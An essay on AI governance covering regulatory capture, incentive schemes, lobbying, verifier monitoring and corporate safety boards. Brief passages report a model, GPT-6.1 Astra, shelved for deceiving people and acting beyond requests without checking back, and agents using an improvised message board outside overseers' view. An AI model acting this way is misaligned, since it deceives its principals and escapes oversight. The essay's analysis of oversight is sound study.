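One advantage of a price is that it can reward foreign developers for letting inspectors in. The European Union is introducing a charge on the carbon emitted in making imported steel and cement, and it uses default emissions values for importers that lack verified data. A country could likewise charge foreign AI developers the highest rate unless an approved inspector had checked their safeguards. This would give a Chinese developer with many foreign customers a reason to accept inspection even without a treaty, but it would not affect a military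 project that sells no products.

### Testing the race and the inspectors

Much of the disagreement depends on how much developers lose by finishing second. Governments could measure this by recording, for every safety delay of at least a month, how much business the developer lost and whether its rivals slowed down or sped up. If developers usually kept their customers after such delays, the winner-take-all model would be too pessimistic, and modest penalties might be enough. If rivals quickly took those customers, only limits that bound every developer would be likely to last.

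To find out whether strict rules drive developers away, officials could track where companies train their largest models before and after new laws take effect. Company headquarters are a poor measure because a developer can move its legal address without moving its engineers or computers.

Verification would be easier to test. Several governments could ask data centres to run 200 large computing jobs, 20 of them training runs disguised as other work. Inspectors would see only electricity use, chip records and network traffic. If they found 18 of the 20 with few false alarms, governments could enforce a joint limit on large training runs, and Koonin's objection would apply mainly to smaller ones. If they found only five, a slowdown agreement with China would depend largely on trust, and governments would do better to follow his advice and spend more on defences against dangerous AI.

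## Capture of regulators and of incentive schemes

A developer that dislikes its country's rules can move abroad, but it can also try to change the rules at home or win over the people who apply them. *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (Wei, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) reserves the term "regulatory capture" for cases where industry influence produces a policy that goes against the public interest. A company getting the policy it asked for isn't necessarily capture, since that policy may be in the public interest.

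### How companies win over an agency

Companies seldom bribe officials with cash. *The Politics of Government Decision-Making* (Laffont and Tirole, 1988) describes indirect payments, such as campaign contributions to politicians with influence over the agency. A company can also make an official's life easier by not criticising the agency in public.

The prospect of a job can affect an official's decisions years before anyone makes an offer. Wei and colleagues give the example of Cédric O, a former senior French official known as a critic of the technology industry. He co-founded the AI company Mistral and then lobbied for a provision in the EU's AI Act that would have exempted the company from some requirements. A ban on such moves would harm AI oversight, because few people outside the developers know how to evaluate a frontier model.

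Agencies also depend on companies for information. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) lists rapid innovation, an information gap between industry and regulators, and concentrated resources as conditions that make capture more likely, and frontier AI has all three. But companies don't seem to dominate the public record. In *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026) analysed 2,664 comments on 40 federal proposals and requests for information about AI. Businesses cited less evidence than other commenters in comments of the same length, while universities, governments and civil society groups cited more research and law. Tran and colleagues conclude there is little sign of capture through public comments alone. Their method counts citations, so it can't detect what companies tell officials in private meetings or which test results they withhold.

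Finally, officials may come to share executives' outlook. Experts raised the influence of status in seven of Wei and colleagues' 17 interviews, and one said politicians want to be close to "the cool tech CEO". This is the hardest kind of influence to police because nobody has to break a rule or expect a favour.

### Stigler's argument

Stigler argued in *The theory of economic regulation* (1971) that industries, as a rule, acquire regulation and shape it for their own benefit. He starts from how much each side has at stake. Quotas on imported oil, for example, cost Americans at least $5 billion a year, or roughly $25 each. Few voters would spend an evening studying oil policy to save $25, but the oil companies had billions at stake and could offer politicians votes and money. A politician who refused them would face a well-funded opponent and get little thanks from everyone else.

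Stigler also explained that an industry might prefer a quota to a cash subsidy because new companies would enter to share the cash, whereas a quota or licence can keep them out. He therefore expected every industry with enough political power to try to control entry. The agency that regulated American airlines, for example, hadn't allowed a single new major carrier since its creation in 1938.

George Stigler argued that "as a rule" an industry acquires its regulation and benefits most from it. ProMarket calls "as a rule" an overclaim. The theory also fits poorly with the early twentieth century, when the public demanded regulation of American railroads, food and medicines. The economist Sam Peltzman defends a milder version, according to Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022). He accepts that a rule can improve health or safety on balance and still favour large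 companies, which can more easily afford to comply.

### A supervisor who can hide evidence

Stigler treated the government as a single seller of favours. Tirole (1985), in *Hierarchies and Bureaucracies*, studied how coalitions within an organisation can reduce supervision and the flow of information. Laffont and Tirole then applied this idea to regulation by modelling a firm, an agency that supervises it, and Congress, which relies on the agency for information.

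The agency sometimes finds proof that the firm's costs are low. If Congress sees the proof, it stops overpaying the firm, which loses an amount R. The agency can hide the proof but can't forge it. The firm would spend up to R to keep it hidden, but favours are inefficient. A future job or a pleasant dinner is worth less to the official than it costs the firm. If each dollar the firm spends is worth k dollars to the official, the official reports honestly only if the extra reward for doing so, w, satisfies

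w ≥ kR.

Suppose an official finds evidence that a model needs another safeguard, which would cost the developer $100 million in delays. With k at 0.2, the developer has to spend $5 to give the official something worth $1. It could offer favours worth up to $20 million to the official, so honest reporting requires a reward of at least that much.

| What the firm would lose (R) | Efficiency of favours (k) | Reward needed for honest reporting |
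| --- | --- | --- |
| $100 million | 0.2 | $20 million |
| $100 million | 0.05 | $5 million |
| $25 million | 0.2 | $5 million |
| $2 billion | 0.2 | $400 million |

No government pays officials like this. The threat of punishment helps only a little. If an official who hid evidence had a 30% chance of being caught, and being caught ended a career worth $5 million, the threat would offset only $1.5 million of the $20 million. Large rewards for bad news would also tempt officials to exaggerate it, a problem that Laffont and Tirole avoid by assuming that nobody can forge evidence.

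The other option is to reduce the firm's stake, which in the model is the extra profit it makes when Congress doesn't know that its costs are low. This profit is larger when the contract rewards cost-cutting more strongly, so a greater threat of capture calls for weaker incentives. It also calls for less discretion, which Laffont and Tirole measure by how much regulatory decisions change with the agency's report. When decisions depend less on the report, the firm has less reason to influence it. A low-cost firm's ability to influence the report leaves it worse off, because Congress weakens the contract's incentives in advance.

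In *Market Failures and Public Policy*, Tirole (2014) advises against powerful incentives unless the regulator is independent of the industry or there is enough competition. For AI, this is a reason to be cautious about menus that save a developer hundreds of millions of dollars if an official classes it as safe. But weaker incentives also give developers less reason to become safe, and the advice doesn't work for emergencies. An order that halts a dangerous model may cost its developer $2 billion, and a government can't reduce that cost without giving up the power to halt the model. It would do better to have several teams hold the evidence. If any of three teams could reveal it, the developer would have to buy the silence of all three, and the reward each team needed for revealing it would fall by two-thirds.

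Pressure from opposing groups doesn't necessarily cancel out. Laffont and Tirole add to their model local residents who suffer from the firm's pollution. The residents want the agency to hide proof that costs are high, because Congress chooses lower output without it. The firm also benefits from keeping Congress uninformed, though it wants to hide different facts. Something similar could happen with AI. Ball warns in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) that AI threatens many established groups, including teachers, lawyers and the healthcare industry, and that these groups might also influence a central regulator. Developers would want the regulator to play down evidence of danger, while a threatened profession would want it to play down evidence of safety.

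### Rules that are harder to subvert

Glaeser and Shleifer (2001), in *The Rise of the Regulatory State*, consider how a society should enforce the law when rich companies can corrupt or intimidate the enforcers, or wear them down with delays. They argue that companies have more reason to subvert liability than rules about precautions, because liability carries a small chance of a large payment.

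Suppose a $10 million precaution would eliminate a 2% chance of a $1 billion accident, and a company can escape either an inspector or a court by spending $50 million. If a rule requires the precaution, the company complies, because that is cheaper than subverting the inspector. If the company is only liable for accidents, it can wait until one happens and then spend $50 million to escape the $1 billion judgment. Its expected cost of going without the precaution is therefore 2% of $50 million, or $1 million, so it skips the precaution.

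Glaeser and Shleifer use this to explain why the United States moved from lawsuits to regulation between 1887 and 1917. Railroads and other large companies had far more money than the people they injured, and some bribed judges and juries. Families of workers killed in industrial accidents received about eight months' pay on average, and about 40% received nothing. In the model, liability works best where the legal system is hardest to subvert, and regulation is better where the legal system is somewhat weaker. Where it is very weak, the best policy may be to have neither, because companies would subvert whatever rules existed.

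This argument counts against the multibillion-dollar near-miss damages that Weil proposes, since a developer facing an $8 billion award would fight it by every available means. It supports inspections and modest precautions, such as isolating test systems, more than a power to halt models. If escaping an inspector cost $50 million, a company wouldn't do it to avoid a $10 million precaution, but it would to avoid a $2 billion halt.

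*Regulation, competition, and the social control of business* replies that an institution's form matters less than features such as whether it is centralised and whether others can contest its decisions. This correction is fair, because a regulator whose chief can quietly drop a case may be easier to subvert than a court where the victim can appeal.

### Capture at the drafting stage

An incentive scheme leaves officials fewer decisions that a company could influence, but someone has to design the scheme. Laffont and Tirole assume that Congress designs it for the public good, and acknowledge that this is an oversimplification because interest groups influence legislators too. Without that assumption, a company can get a favorable scheme from legislators before there is a supervisor to influence.

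In the earlier two-track menu, a penalty of $2 billion made a developer with a 5% risk choose a $50 million review. If lobbyists persuaded the drafters to set the penalty at $900 million, the same developer would expect to pay only $45 million and would skip the review. The scheme would then let risky developers avoid review even if officials ran it honestly.

A cap on liability can similarly weaken a developer's incentive to invest in safety. Suppose a developer could spend $50 million to cut the chance of a $10 billion accident from 3% to 2%. Under full liability, the investment would reduce its expected payments by $100 million, so it would invest. With liability capped at $1 billion, the reduction would be only $10 million, so it wouldn't. Legal shields such as the one in California's SB 813 can remove the incentive altogether.

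Thresholds and exemptions determine who has to obey a rule. Stigler describes a case from the early 1930s, when American railroads were losing freight to trucks. Texas and Louisiana limited trucks to 7,000 pounds of cargo if they served two or more railroad stations, and so competed with trains, but allowed 14,000 pounds if they served only one. Across the states, weight limits were looser where farmers owned more trucks and where trucks threatened railroads less. Limits were also looser where roads were better, so public interest played a part too. Experts told Wei and colleagues that companies tried to weaken Europe's AI Act by widening its exemption for open-source models and raising the computing threshold for advanced models.

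The choice of metric is the least noticeable of these decisions and may be the most important. If a law requires developers to keep dangerous capabilities below a certain level, the test determines what counts as dangerous. A company that helps design an easy test can therefore weaken the law without changing its text.

### What AI companies have done

Wei and colleagues interviewed policy experts from government, universities and civil society in January and February 2024, before the main American AI safety laws existed. None of the experts worked for a developer of general-purpose models at the time.

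| Channel of influence | Interviews that identified it, out of 17 |
| --- | --- |
| Setting the agenda | 15 |
| Lobbying and other advocacy | 13 |
| Influence on academics | 10 |
| Managing information | 9 |
| Status | 7 |
| Influence on the media | 7 |

Most of the experts interviewed didn't think companies had already captured American AI policy. They worried mainly that industry influence would lead to weak regulation or none. Only three interviews touched on companies using regulation against competitors. The sample is small, and the interviews are better evidence of what informed observers feared in 2024 than of what companies achieved.

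*Big AI’s Regulatory Capture* (Birhane, Angius and colleagues, 2026), a more critical study, mapped how the industry influences regulation. The University of Edinburgh's *Study maps how ‘Big AI’ influences AI laws and oversight* reports that the most common narratives were that regulation stifles innovation and creates red tape. The study also found lobbying, large political donations, and former policymakers who had gone to work for AI companies. These are examples of attempted influence, and they don't show how much any law changed as a result.

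Spending on lobbying and elections by AI companies and their backers has grown since 2024. OpenAI and Anthropic each reported spending about $3 million on federal lobbying in 2025. Meta reported more than $26 million, though much of that concerned subjects other than AI. Election spending is larger. Leading the Future, a political fund that opposes strict state regulation of AI, launched in August 2025 with more than $100 million in commitments from backers including the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Its first target was Alex Bores, the New York legislator who sponsored the RAISE Act. Stigler's theory predicts this kind of spending, because the threat of a well-funded opponent can discourage other legislators from sponsoring similar bills.

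AI companies don't all want the same rules. In February 2026, Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, a group that supports candidates who favour AI safeguards. Such disagreement may make capture by a single company less likely, but political spending still gives companies a large say in who writes their rules.

### OpenAI's blueprint

On June 2, 2026, OpenAI published a blueprint for a federal law on frontier AI that would build on California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315. The blueprint also called for a stronger CAISI, whistleblower protection and yearly independent audits. Congress would then override state laws on the same risks.

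In a detailed critique dated June 18, the Institute for Security and Technology looked at the choices that would determine whether this law worked. Several are drafting choices of the kind that can weaken a scheme without anyone breaking it:

- CAISI would develop the measures of recursive self-improvement (AI speeding up its own development) together with the developers, and would rely partly on data they supplied.
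- The blueprint never defines "severe risk", although its rules on evaluations, whistleblowers and liability all depend on the term.
- Developers would write their own safety frameworks and reports and decide what to redact.
- CAISI would hire people from industry, but the blueprint doesn't mention recusal rules or a waiting period before they could return.
- State laws could lapse before the federal tests and standards were ready.

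The first point is the most serious. The Institute argues that control over measurement would outlast the law, because the tests would determine what the law requires in practice. It accepts that CAISI needs the industry's expertise, but recommends published methods, independent validation, and final authorship by the public body. The point about timing is also strong, because SB 53 is already in force and there is no agreed way to measure recursive self-improvement.

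Publishing a proposal isn't capture, however, and Congress hasn't simply copied OpenAI's blueprint. The FRONTIER Act, introduced seven weeks after the blueprint, includes a power to halt models, which OpenAI didn't want CAISI to have. The Act also leaves out the whistleblower protections OpenAI had asked for, so the blueprint can't be the source of all its weaknesses.

### Why a company might support safety rules

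The charitable explanation is that OpenAI supports SB 315's requirements because it considers them reasonable and wants one predictable set of rules. One of the experts Wei and colleagues interviewed thought that some companies sincerely put public safety first. Another suggested that large companies want the law to require what they already do, so that they avoid new costs while their competitors have to catch up.

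The R Street Institute, an American think tank that favours free markets, makes a broader version of the second argument using the theory of "Bootleggers and Baptists". The theory is named after the Baptists who supported bans on Sunday alcohol sales on moral grounds and the bootleggers who profited because the bans removed legal competition. In this account, AI safety advocates are the sincere Baptists, and the leading developers are bootleggers who use safety rules to raise their rivals' costs. The institute argues that strong competition gives the developers a motive to do this, citing its estimate that quality-adjusted prices for generative AI have fallen by about 80% since 2023.

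SB 315 is a poor example of regulation that keeps out smaller competitors, although that danger is real. A $5 million audit would cost about 1% of revenue for the smallest developer the law covers and 0.025% for one with $20 billion in revenue. The burden falls more heavily on the smaller company, but it is small compared with the cost of training a frontier model. An expert told Wei and colleagues that the idea of regulatory barriers to entry "just simply doesn't apply" to billion-dollar training runs.

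Mandatory approval before release could protect established developers from new competitors. Suppose a start-up has $600 million and spends $50 million a month. A three-month wait for approval would use up a quarter of its money before it sold anything, whereas an established developer could cover its costs from sales of its earlier models. Regulators should therefore set short deadlines for reviewing new entrants' models and have enough staff to meet them. They shouldn't approve a model automatically when the deadline passes, which OpenAI proposed, because developers would then benefit whenever the agency was short of staff.

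The R Street Institute favors relying mostly on private governance, arguing that competing rule-makers are harder to capture. It cites credit-rating agencies as a model, but their ratings became more lenient and less accurate as competition grew.

A company's detailed requests are better evidence of its motives than its public support for a bill. Wei and colleagues report that many companies that publicly support AI regulation are much less supportive in private. If a developer backs audits but opposes letting the state choose the auditor, it probably wants audits more to reassure the public than to have its work scrutinized.

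### Which kind of capture is easier to undo

Companies can influence both an agency's decisions and the text of an incentive scheme, but the effects differ.

| | Agency decisions | Written incentive scheme |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Visibility | Outsiders may never see the evidence that an official ignored | Anyone can read the text, but few can tell what a cap or metric will do |
| Cost to the company | Recurs with new cases and new officials | Falls mostly at the drafting stage |
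| Reversal | A new official can decide the next case differently | Usually requires a new law or formal rule |

Suppose lenient treatment is worth $100 million a year to a developer. Keeping an agency friendly costs $15 million a year, while getting a favourable cap into law costs $60 million once. After four years the cap is cheaper, and it survives a change of government. A developer that expects to be in business for a decade should therefore put more effort into the law than into the agency.

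Committing to a fixed penalty makes an incentive scheme credible, but it also prevents officials from correcting a penalty that lobbyists pushed too low. A reasonable compromise is to fix the penalty for each model when the developer chooses its track, and let officials raise the penalty for later models. A clause in the FRONTIER Act does the reverse. It lets officials raise the computing threshold but never lower it, so they can correct only the mistakes that burden developers.

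Lobbyists can weaken an agency's powers or budget in the bill that creates it, and then try to influence its officials. But if the agency has adequate powers and staff, its next head can start correcting a decision that was too lenient without waiting for Congress.

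## Holding oversight bodies to account

The new head of an agency can reverse a predecessor's lenient decision, but only if somebody notices it. Incentive schemes also depend on someone to check the evidence and collect the penalties, and that person has interests too. In his Nobel lecture, Hurwicz discussed this problem as a version of the Roman poet Juvenal's question about who will guard the guardians.

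### How the chain of guardians can end

Some economists argue that a good mechanism enforces itself, because in a Nash equilibrium nobody gains by changing strategy alone. Hurwicz rejects this argument because it considers only legal strategies. Reporting a dangerous model honestly may be a developer's best legal option, but the developer may still gain by forging the test results. Enforcement succeeds when illegal options are less attractive than legal ones, so somebody has to catch forgers.

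If developers can bribe that person, a second guardian has to watch the first, a third has to watch the second, and so on. Hurwicz describes several ways to end the chain:

- Some officials are honest and have enough power or public respect to restrain others. Hurwicz calls them "intervenors".
- Voters can remove an elected supervisor who tolerates corruption, which gives the next one a selfish reason to behave.
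- Ambition can do the same work. In one agency, staff took bribes and passed a share up to their supervisors, until senior judicial officials set up a sting that also advanced their own careers.
- Guardians can form a circle. One guard protects the treasure, a second checks on the first, and a third checks on the second. The first guard also checks on the third.

AI oversight could work as such a circle, with a verifier checking the developer, an agency checking the verifier, and the developer able to take the agency to court. But the circle fails if its members gain more from protecting one another than from checking one another, as when a firm and its supervisor agree to hide evidence. Voters are outside the circle, but few of them can tell whether a safety test is too easy, so they depend on courts, journalists and employees to tell them.

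### Planting faults for the monitor to find

*But Who will Monitor the Monitor?* (Rahman, 2010) shows how to keep a monitor diligent when nobody else can see whether it did the work. Ann owns a restaurant and hires Bob to compare the till with the bills every night. If she pays him a bonus for finding a mismatch, he can invent one, and if she pays him a flat wage, he can skip the count. So on some nights Ann secretly takes money from the till. On those nights she pays Bob only if he reports a mismatch, and on the others only if he reports none. Bob has to count the money to know which answer will earn his wage.

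A government could pay AI verifiers in the same way if it planted faults for them to find. Suppose a careful assessment costs a verifier $1 million more than a careless one, and the government plants a fault in 10% of the model copies it sends out. The government pays $11 million when the verifier finds a planted fault, about $1.22 million when the verifier correctly passes a clean copy, and nothing for a wrong answer.

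| What the verifier does | Expected payment | Extra cost | Expected profit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Checks every copy carefully | $2.2 million | $1 million | $1.2 million |
| Passes every copy without checking | $1.1 million | None | $1.1 million |
| Reports a fault in every copy without checking | $1.1 million | None | $1.1 million |

If careful work costs an extra c and the government plants faults in a share q of the copies, it has to pay more than c/q for finding a fault and more than c/(1 − q) for correctly passing a clean copy. If c is $1 million and the government plants faults in only 1% of copies, it has to pay more than $100 million for each fault found. Rahman acknowledges that rare tests require very large payments.

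He also acknowledges that the contract is vulnerable to collusion. If a developer plants the fault at the government's request, the developer can tell the verifier where to look. A government team should therefore plant the fault itself and keep it secret from the staff who deal with the verifier.

AI models also have real faults that nobody planted. Under the contract as written, a verifier that found one in a supposedly clean copy would lose its payment. The government should pay the same amount for any serious fault that a second team can reproduce.

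Finally, Ann could cheat Bob by lying about whether she took any money. A government could likewise lie to a verifier about whether it planted any faults, so it should give a sealed record of them to a court or another independent body beforehand.

American agencies already use covert tests. Airport security managers insert images of bombs into the pictures that baggage screeners see. Investigators from the Government Accountability Office (GAO) have smuggled nuclear materials across the border to test the border patrol. The GAO's tests are the better model for AI oversight because they check the government itself. Its investigators could send an AI agency a realistic but fictitious incident report and measure how long the agency took to ask about it.

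### What each overseer can lose

Oversight bodies answer to different people and lose different things when they fail.

| Body | Who can remove it or its leaders | What it loses by failing | What outsiders can usually see |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Public agency | The elected official who appointed its head; the legislature can cut its budget | Money, powers and reputation | Published reasons, legislative audits and court records |
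| Private verifier | The licensing authority, and often the client | Its licence, future fees and damages for false statements | A summary or redacted report |
| Insurer | Its owners and the insurance regulator | Its own capital | Its accounts, but rarely its assessment of a developer |
| Company board | Whoever appoints the directors | The directors' seats and reputations | What the company chooses or has to disclose |

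Courts are better at restraining an agency that does too much than at correcting one that does too little. A developer can challenge an order that halts its model, but hardly anyone can challenge an agency's failure to issue one. The US Supreme Court held in *Heckler v. Chaney* (1985) that courts should generally presume they can't review an agency's decision not to enforce. Legislative auditors therefore need to look at the cases an agency dropped as well as the orders it issued.

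Liability for false statements applies to a verifier that claims to have run a test it skipped, but not to one that ran an easy test and described it accurately. Licensing officials have to handle the second case, so they need enough expertise to recognise an easy test.

An insurer risks its own money, but solvency rules won't necessarily make it careful about catastrophes. European rules, for example, require an insurer to hold enough capital to survive all but the worst year in 200. An insurer could meet that standard and still fail in a 1-in-1,000-year AI disaster. The rules also test whether the insurer can pay claims, not whether it made a developer safer.

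### OpenAI's foundation and safety committee

A company board can act sooner than any outsider because it can see a model before release. The most detailed example is OpenAI, where a nonprofit, the OpenAI Foundation, controls the for-profit company. The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) set out the terms on which the state would not object to OpenAI's October 2025 restructuring.

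The Foundation has strong formal powers. It alone appoints the company's directors, and it can remove them. Its Safety and Security Committee can require safeguards or halt a release, even when the model is within OpenAI's own risk thresholds. The company also had to sign a contract that in effect requires the committee's approval for the company's actions on safety and security. On those subjects, the company's directors may consider only OpenAI's mission of ensuring that artificial general intelligence benefits humanity, and not the interests of shareholders.

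The attorney general has some ways to check this. The Foundation must give the attorney general at least 21 days' notice before it consents to a change of control or a change to the company's mission. It must also give advance notice of any material change to the committee's authority, and it pays for the experts the attorney general hires to review the major changes. Senior company staff must be available to meet state officials every quarter. But the memorandum doesn't expressly require OpenAI to tell the state when the committee blocks a model, or when it approves one despite a warning.

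The main weakness is that the two boards have nearly the same members. Nine of the Foundation's 11 directors also sit on the company's board, according to the *OpenAI Report Card*, a critical review of the agreement's first year. They would be judging their own board if the Foundation considered replacing it. The two exceptions are Zico Kolter, who chairs the safety committee, and Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who joined in September 2026. The Foundation made Christiano a non-voting observer on the company's board, so he can hear its discussions without sharing its duties to investors.

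The committee has used its powers. Kolter testified in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI that the committee had formally asked for a delay twice, and that its requests for more data had delayed models on many other occasions. He said nobody had resisted. Not For Private Gain (2026), a coalition that opposed the restructuring, considers this encouraging but notes that the public doesn't know when or why the delays happened. The lack of resistance could mean that managers respect the committee, or that it has asked only for things they could easily accept.

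The coalition also found no public evidence that the committee has staff, although its members are part-time. Without staff, the committee may not hear about problems it needs to stop. OpenAI employees noticed agents using an improvised message board in May, two months before the Hugging Face attack, but nobody outside OpenAI knows whether the committee was told. OpenAI has said that the committee is overseeing its investigation of the attack, but the committee may also need to investigate its own role in what happened.

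The scope of the committee's right of approval is also unclear, because OpenAI hasn't published the contract that defines it. Under OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company wrote to comply with Californian and European law, staff present material changes to the committee "for oversight". That wording doesn't specify whether the committee can reject a change that weakens the framework.

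The Foundation's power to appoint and remove directors may also be weaker in practice than on paper. In November 2023, the nonprofit's board dismissed OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. Nearly all the company's employees threatened to leave, and he returned within five days. Most of the directors who had voted to dismiss him then left the board. A future board would know that using its strongest power might lead the company's staff to leave. Halting one model is a smaller step and probably easier to sustain.

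### Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

Anthropic lets outsiders elect and remove some of its directors, with the number rising in stages to a majority of the board. They do this as trustees of its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which holds a special class of shares. When Anthropic announced the trust in 2023, it said the trustees would have no financial stake in the company. The trustees choose their own successors.

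The Trust's best-known uses of this power are its appointments of Jay Kreps, a software executive, to the board in 2024 and Reed Hastings, the co-founder of Netflix, in 2025. Appointments reveal little about whether the Trust would stand up to management, because a company may welcome the people appointed.

The Trust can choose directors but has no known power to halt a release itself. OpenAI's committee can halt a release, but it relies on the Foundation's board to replace directors. The Trust's approach is slower because, if Anthropic's board approved a dangerous model, the model might be public before the trustees could replace the directors they had elected.

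Anthropic dropped its pause pledge in February 2026. Under the safety policy then in force, the board had to approve changes but only had to consult the Trust. Publishing the trustees' advice would show whether they supported the change and, if they didn't, how the board responded.

A large enough supermajority of shareholders can also change the Trust's powers without the trustees' consent, which Anthropic describes as a safeguard in case the experiment goes wrong. This protects the company from incompetent trustees, but investors could also use it to weaken the Trust when it was most inconvenient to them. Anthropic should at least have to announce any such vote in advance.

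### Who shelved GPT-6.1 Astra

In September 2026, OpenAI cancelled the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said the model had shown high levels of deception and had gone beyond what people asked it to do without checking back (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). The model was expected to be much better at working without human help (Gangwar, 2026, *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*).

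This is good evidence that OpenAI will sometimes give up a release for safety reasons. It is much weaker evidence that anyone can make it do so, because Jain's public explanation doesn't identify who decided. There are at least three possibilities:

1. Managers decided for themselves, and the committee merely learned of it. The case then shows that these managers were careful on this occasion.
2. The company's internal Safety Advisory Group recommended against release and managers agreed. The internal process worked, but nobody tested the committee.
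3. Managers wanted to release the model and the committee refused. The committee would then have overruled people with a strong commercial interest, which is what it is for.

OpenAI's accounts of other decisions leave out the same information. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes how the company paused some training for two weeks after the Hugging Face attack, held back larger training runs for longer, and restarted the biggest on August 28. It doesn't mention the committee. Restarting deserved an explanation at least as much as pausing did, since restarting was the step that could do harm.

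A one-page record of each major decision would solve most of this problem. It would show which body decided, what the safety staff recommended, whether the committee voted and whether anyone dissented. OpenAI could leave out technical details that might help an attacker and still show who was responsible.

The FRONTIER Act wouldn't require such a record, and it lets the developer make the first decision about release. ARI's *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* objects to giving developers that decision because they have a strong incentive to release risky systems. The government's power to halt a model afterwards partly addresses this objection, but officials would use that power better if they knew who inside the company had disagreed with the decision.

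### Whistleblowers

Employees can report a developer, an auditor that skipped its tests or an agency that ignored a warning. American securities law provides for payments to whistleblowers. Since 2010, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) has had a programme that pays them 10% to 30% of the money it collects when their original information leads to penalties of more than $1 million. Its largest award, in 2023, was $279 million.

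There is decent evidence that whistleblowers help enforcement. Andrew Call and colleagues (2018) studied American enforcement actions over false financial reporting and found that those involving whistleblowers began sooner and ended in larger penalties and longer prison sentences. Whistleblowers may be drawn to the worst cases, so they might not have caused the whole difference.

Some evidence on rewards comes from outside securities law. Alexander Dyck, Adair Morse and Luigi Zingales (2010) studied large American corporate frauds and found that employees exposed 41% of those in healthcare, where people who report fraud against the government can claim a share of the money recovered. Employees exposed only 14% in industries without such rewards. The gap is large, though other differences between healthcare and those industries may explain part of it.

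Current AI laws protect whistleblowers rather than pay them. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* explains that Illinois will forbid developers to retaliate against employees who reasonably report a violation or a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. Large developers must also run an anonymous reporting channel, give the reporting employee monthly updates, and report quarterly to officers and directors, excluding any who are implicated.

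The protection covers only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer who keeps servers running and notices agents exchanging messages might not qualify. Because the rule binds developers, it also does little for someone who works for a verifier or an insurer. Illinois should cover anyone whose job exposes them to the relevant information, including contractors and auditors' staff.

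The federal bill is weaker because, as ARI points out, it lets people report safety incidents but gives whistleblowers no way to report violations of its rules. An employee who knew that a developer had misled its verifier might have nothing they could report until a model caused a safety incident.

Rewards would work only with larger penalties. Illinois's maximum fine for a first violation is $1 million, which wouldn't exceed the SEC's threshold. A 30% reward would give an employee $300,000, probably less than a senior researcher would lose by being shut out of the industry for a year. If a developer violated a federal emergency order for ten days and paid the maximum $100 million, a reward of 10% to 30% would be $10 million to $30 million.

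Rewards attract weak tips as well as good ones. The SEC received more than 18,000 tips in its 2023 fiscal year and paid 68 people. An AI regulator with a few dozen staff would need to limit rewards to evidence it could check, such as logs or test results. It should also pay for warnings that prevent harm, since paying employees a share of the eventual fine gives them some reason to wait until the violation gets worse.

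Even a confidential report can expose its source. *Corruption, Intimidation, and Whistle-blowing* (Chassang and Padró i Miquel, 2014) analyses a wrongdoer who threatens to punish a likely informant whenever officials intervene. If an agency inspects only after complaints, the developer can infer from any inspection that somebody complained. Suppose employees complain in 10% of quarters. If the agency inspects in all of those quarters and in a random 20% of the others, only about 36% of its inspections will follow a complaint. The random inspections make it harder for the developer to know whether there is an informant to punish.

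### When the government is the danger

Most of these checks are meant to stop an overseer from being too lenient. The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic shows the opposite danger, that officials may use a security power to punish a developer. Anthropic wanted assurances that the military wouldn't use its Claude models for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused to accept any restrictions, and the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk.

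Two courts reached different conclusions about two versions of the designation, as the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer explained in November 2026 in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld*. In August, a federal court in California found that one was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. On September 25, a federal appeals court voted two to one to uphold the other, which rested on a different law. The majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk. In October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, but the ruling still stood in mid-November.

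The two rulings don't strictly contradict each other, because they apply different laws, but together they suggest that courts are an unreliable protection against this kind of pressure. A developer can win its challenge to one designation and still be subject to another. Judges also tend to defer to the government on national security, where they can see less of the evidence.

The majority's reasoning is troubling for AI oversight. Every developer that updates its own models can influence them, so the government could use this ground against any company it disliked. If a developer can lose government business for limiting how the military uses its models, other developers have a reason not to set limits.

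This is a serious argument against giving officials vague powers over AI, but a weaker one against giving them any powers at all. The FRONTIER Act's emergency orders would have expiry dates, written findings and court review, but an official might still threaten to issue one to win a contract dispute. Congress should bar officials who buy AI for the government from taking part in decisions to halt a model. It should also require a technical body such as CAISI to publish its view of the danger, with secrets removed, before an order becomes final. A judge would then have good reason to ask the Secretary to explain any order that went against that advice.

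### Signs of an accountable overseer

When Christiano joined OpenAI's committee, he wrote in *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (2026) that people should judge AI developers by "externally verifiable behavior and results". The same standard should apply to the people who oversee those developers.

The most convincing sign would be an overseer that hurt the interests of those who could dismiss it and kept its position. For a company committee, that means stopping a model that managers wanted to release. For a verifier, it means giving a large client a failing result, and for an agency, acting against a company with friends in government. Outsiders need to know about the disagreement as well as the outcome, because a cancelled release looks the same whether the overseer insisted on the cancellation or only heard about it afterwards.

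Such conflicts may be rare, and an overseer that has never blocked anything might have careful developers to watch. Drills could help show whether it would catch a serious problem. Outside experts could give OpenAI's committee 20 realistic release files, five of them with a serious omission, such as a monitoring system that wasn't running during a dangerous test. That example would be fair, since OpenAI has admitted that its monitors of models' written reasoning did not run on the evaluations behind the Hugging Face attack. If the committee missed four of the five, its record of smooth cooperation with managers would be little evidence that it oversees them well, and the Foundation would have a strong reason to give it full-time staff.
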